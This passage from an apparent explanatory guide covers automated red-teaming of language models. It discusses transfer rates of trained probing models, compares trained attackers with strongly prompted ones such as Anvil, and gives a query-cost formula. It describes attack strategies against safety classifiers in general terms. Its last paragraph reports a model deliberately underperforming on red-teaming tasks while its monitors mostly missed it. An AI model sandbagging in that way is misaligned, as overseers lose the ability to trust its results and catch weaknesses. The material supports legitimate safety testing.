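In the invented table, the probing model trained against A succeeded against B 20% of the time. Interpreting that rate requires two others, the untrained model's success rate against B and that of a model trained against B itself. Suppose the untrained model's prompts succeed against B 10% of the time. Training against A then raised the rate by 10 percentage points, while training against B raised it by 40, so about a quarter of the possible gain carried over.

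Atoxia's tests on closed models lacked an untrained baseline. Without one, a tester might credit training with skill the prober already had. A high transfer rate with a proper baseline is good evidence that the two targets share a weakness, but it doesn't show what the weakness is.

A low transfer rate is harder to interpret, because the second target may be safer or the probing model may have learned something peculiar to the first. The collapsed probing model's one prompt never worked on nine of ten other models, but a more varied probing model succeeded against all ten, so the failures did not show that those nine were safe. Testers should not treat failed transfer as evidence of safety unless they have also trained a probing model directly against the second target.

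### Training a probing model or prompting a strong one

Papers on trained probing models usually include an untrained baseline, but it is often the same small model before training. In *PISmith*, for example, the rival search methods all used the 4-billion-parameter model that the trained attacker started from. One of them could write up to 50 prompts per task, in ten parallel streams of five attempts. Using the same model helps isolate the effect of training, but it can't show whether a much stronger model would do better without training.

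Anvil is the best evidence that a strong model can probe a target effectively by relying mainly on its existing ability to reason and use tools. It runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each session adapts to the target's replies. It can also give the sessions initial strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns.

Anthropic compared its system with the best human submissions from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the bounties ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and tested classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system found a more serious failure than people had in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight challenges and three classifier generations, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people in one of the bounties spent 430 hours over more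 than seven weeks and found a highly serious failure on only one of the eight challenges. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that Anthropic released the results itself, without independent validation.

Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of hidden reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. This widely repeated comparison is less informative because each count is a single observation, and the number of tries before a first success can easily be several times larger or smaller on a second attempt. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by 102,200 requests, which is a more reliable comparison.

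A prober's success also depends on the tools around its model. On similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous best automated system completed 75. The older system could back up and retry a conversation but lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores and exploring complex strategies. Stronger Claude models also generally made Anvil more successful.

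None of this shows that prompting beats training, because Anthropic compared Anvil with people and its own older system. A direct test would run a small and a strong model, each with and without training, against the same target with the same total number of queries. *GPT-Red* suggests that a company with enough computing power may want to train the strong model too.

A simple calculation helps with the choice. If a prompt succeeds with probability s₀ before training and s₁ after, and training takes T queries, then training saves queries overall only once the tester wants more than

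T / (1/s₀ − 1/s₁)

successes. In NVIDIA's experiment, the rates on familiar goals were 33.9% and 85%, so training saves about 1.8 queries per success. If training took 100,000 queries, it would pay off only after about 56,000 successes, far more than anyone needs for finding examples. But if training raised the rate from 0.01% to 20%, it would pay off after about ten. Training is therefore most valuable when failures are rare, which is also when it has the most trouble getting started. The formula ignores the cost of running each model, and a large model can cost far more per prompt than a small one.

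To find toxic replies, it makes sense to first prompt a strong model and then use its few successes as a warm start for training. The main risk is that the strong model won't make a real attack. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards of Anvil's own attacking model, the safeguards blocked 97% of sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A tester without access to an unguarded model could therefore find nothing because of the safeguards rather than the target.

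A prober that quietly holds back is harder to notice than one whose sessions are blocked. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Testing the prober on a target with a known weakness would catch some of this, but not if it holds back only on the real target. A tester whose prober finds no toxic outputs should therefore repeat the search with a model from a different developer.
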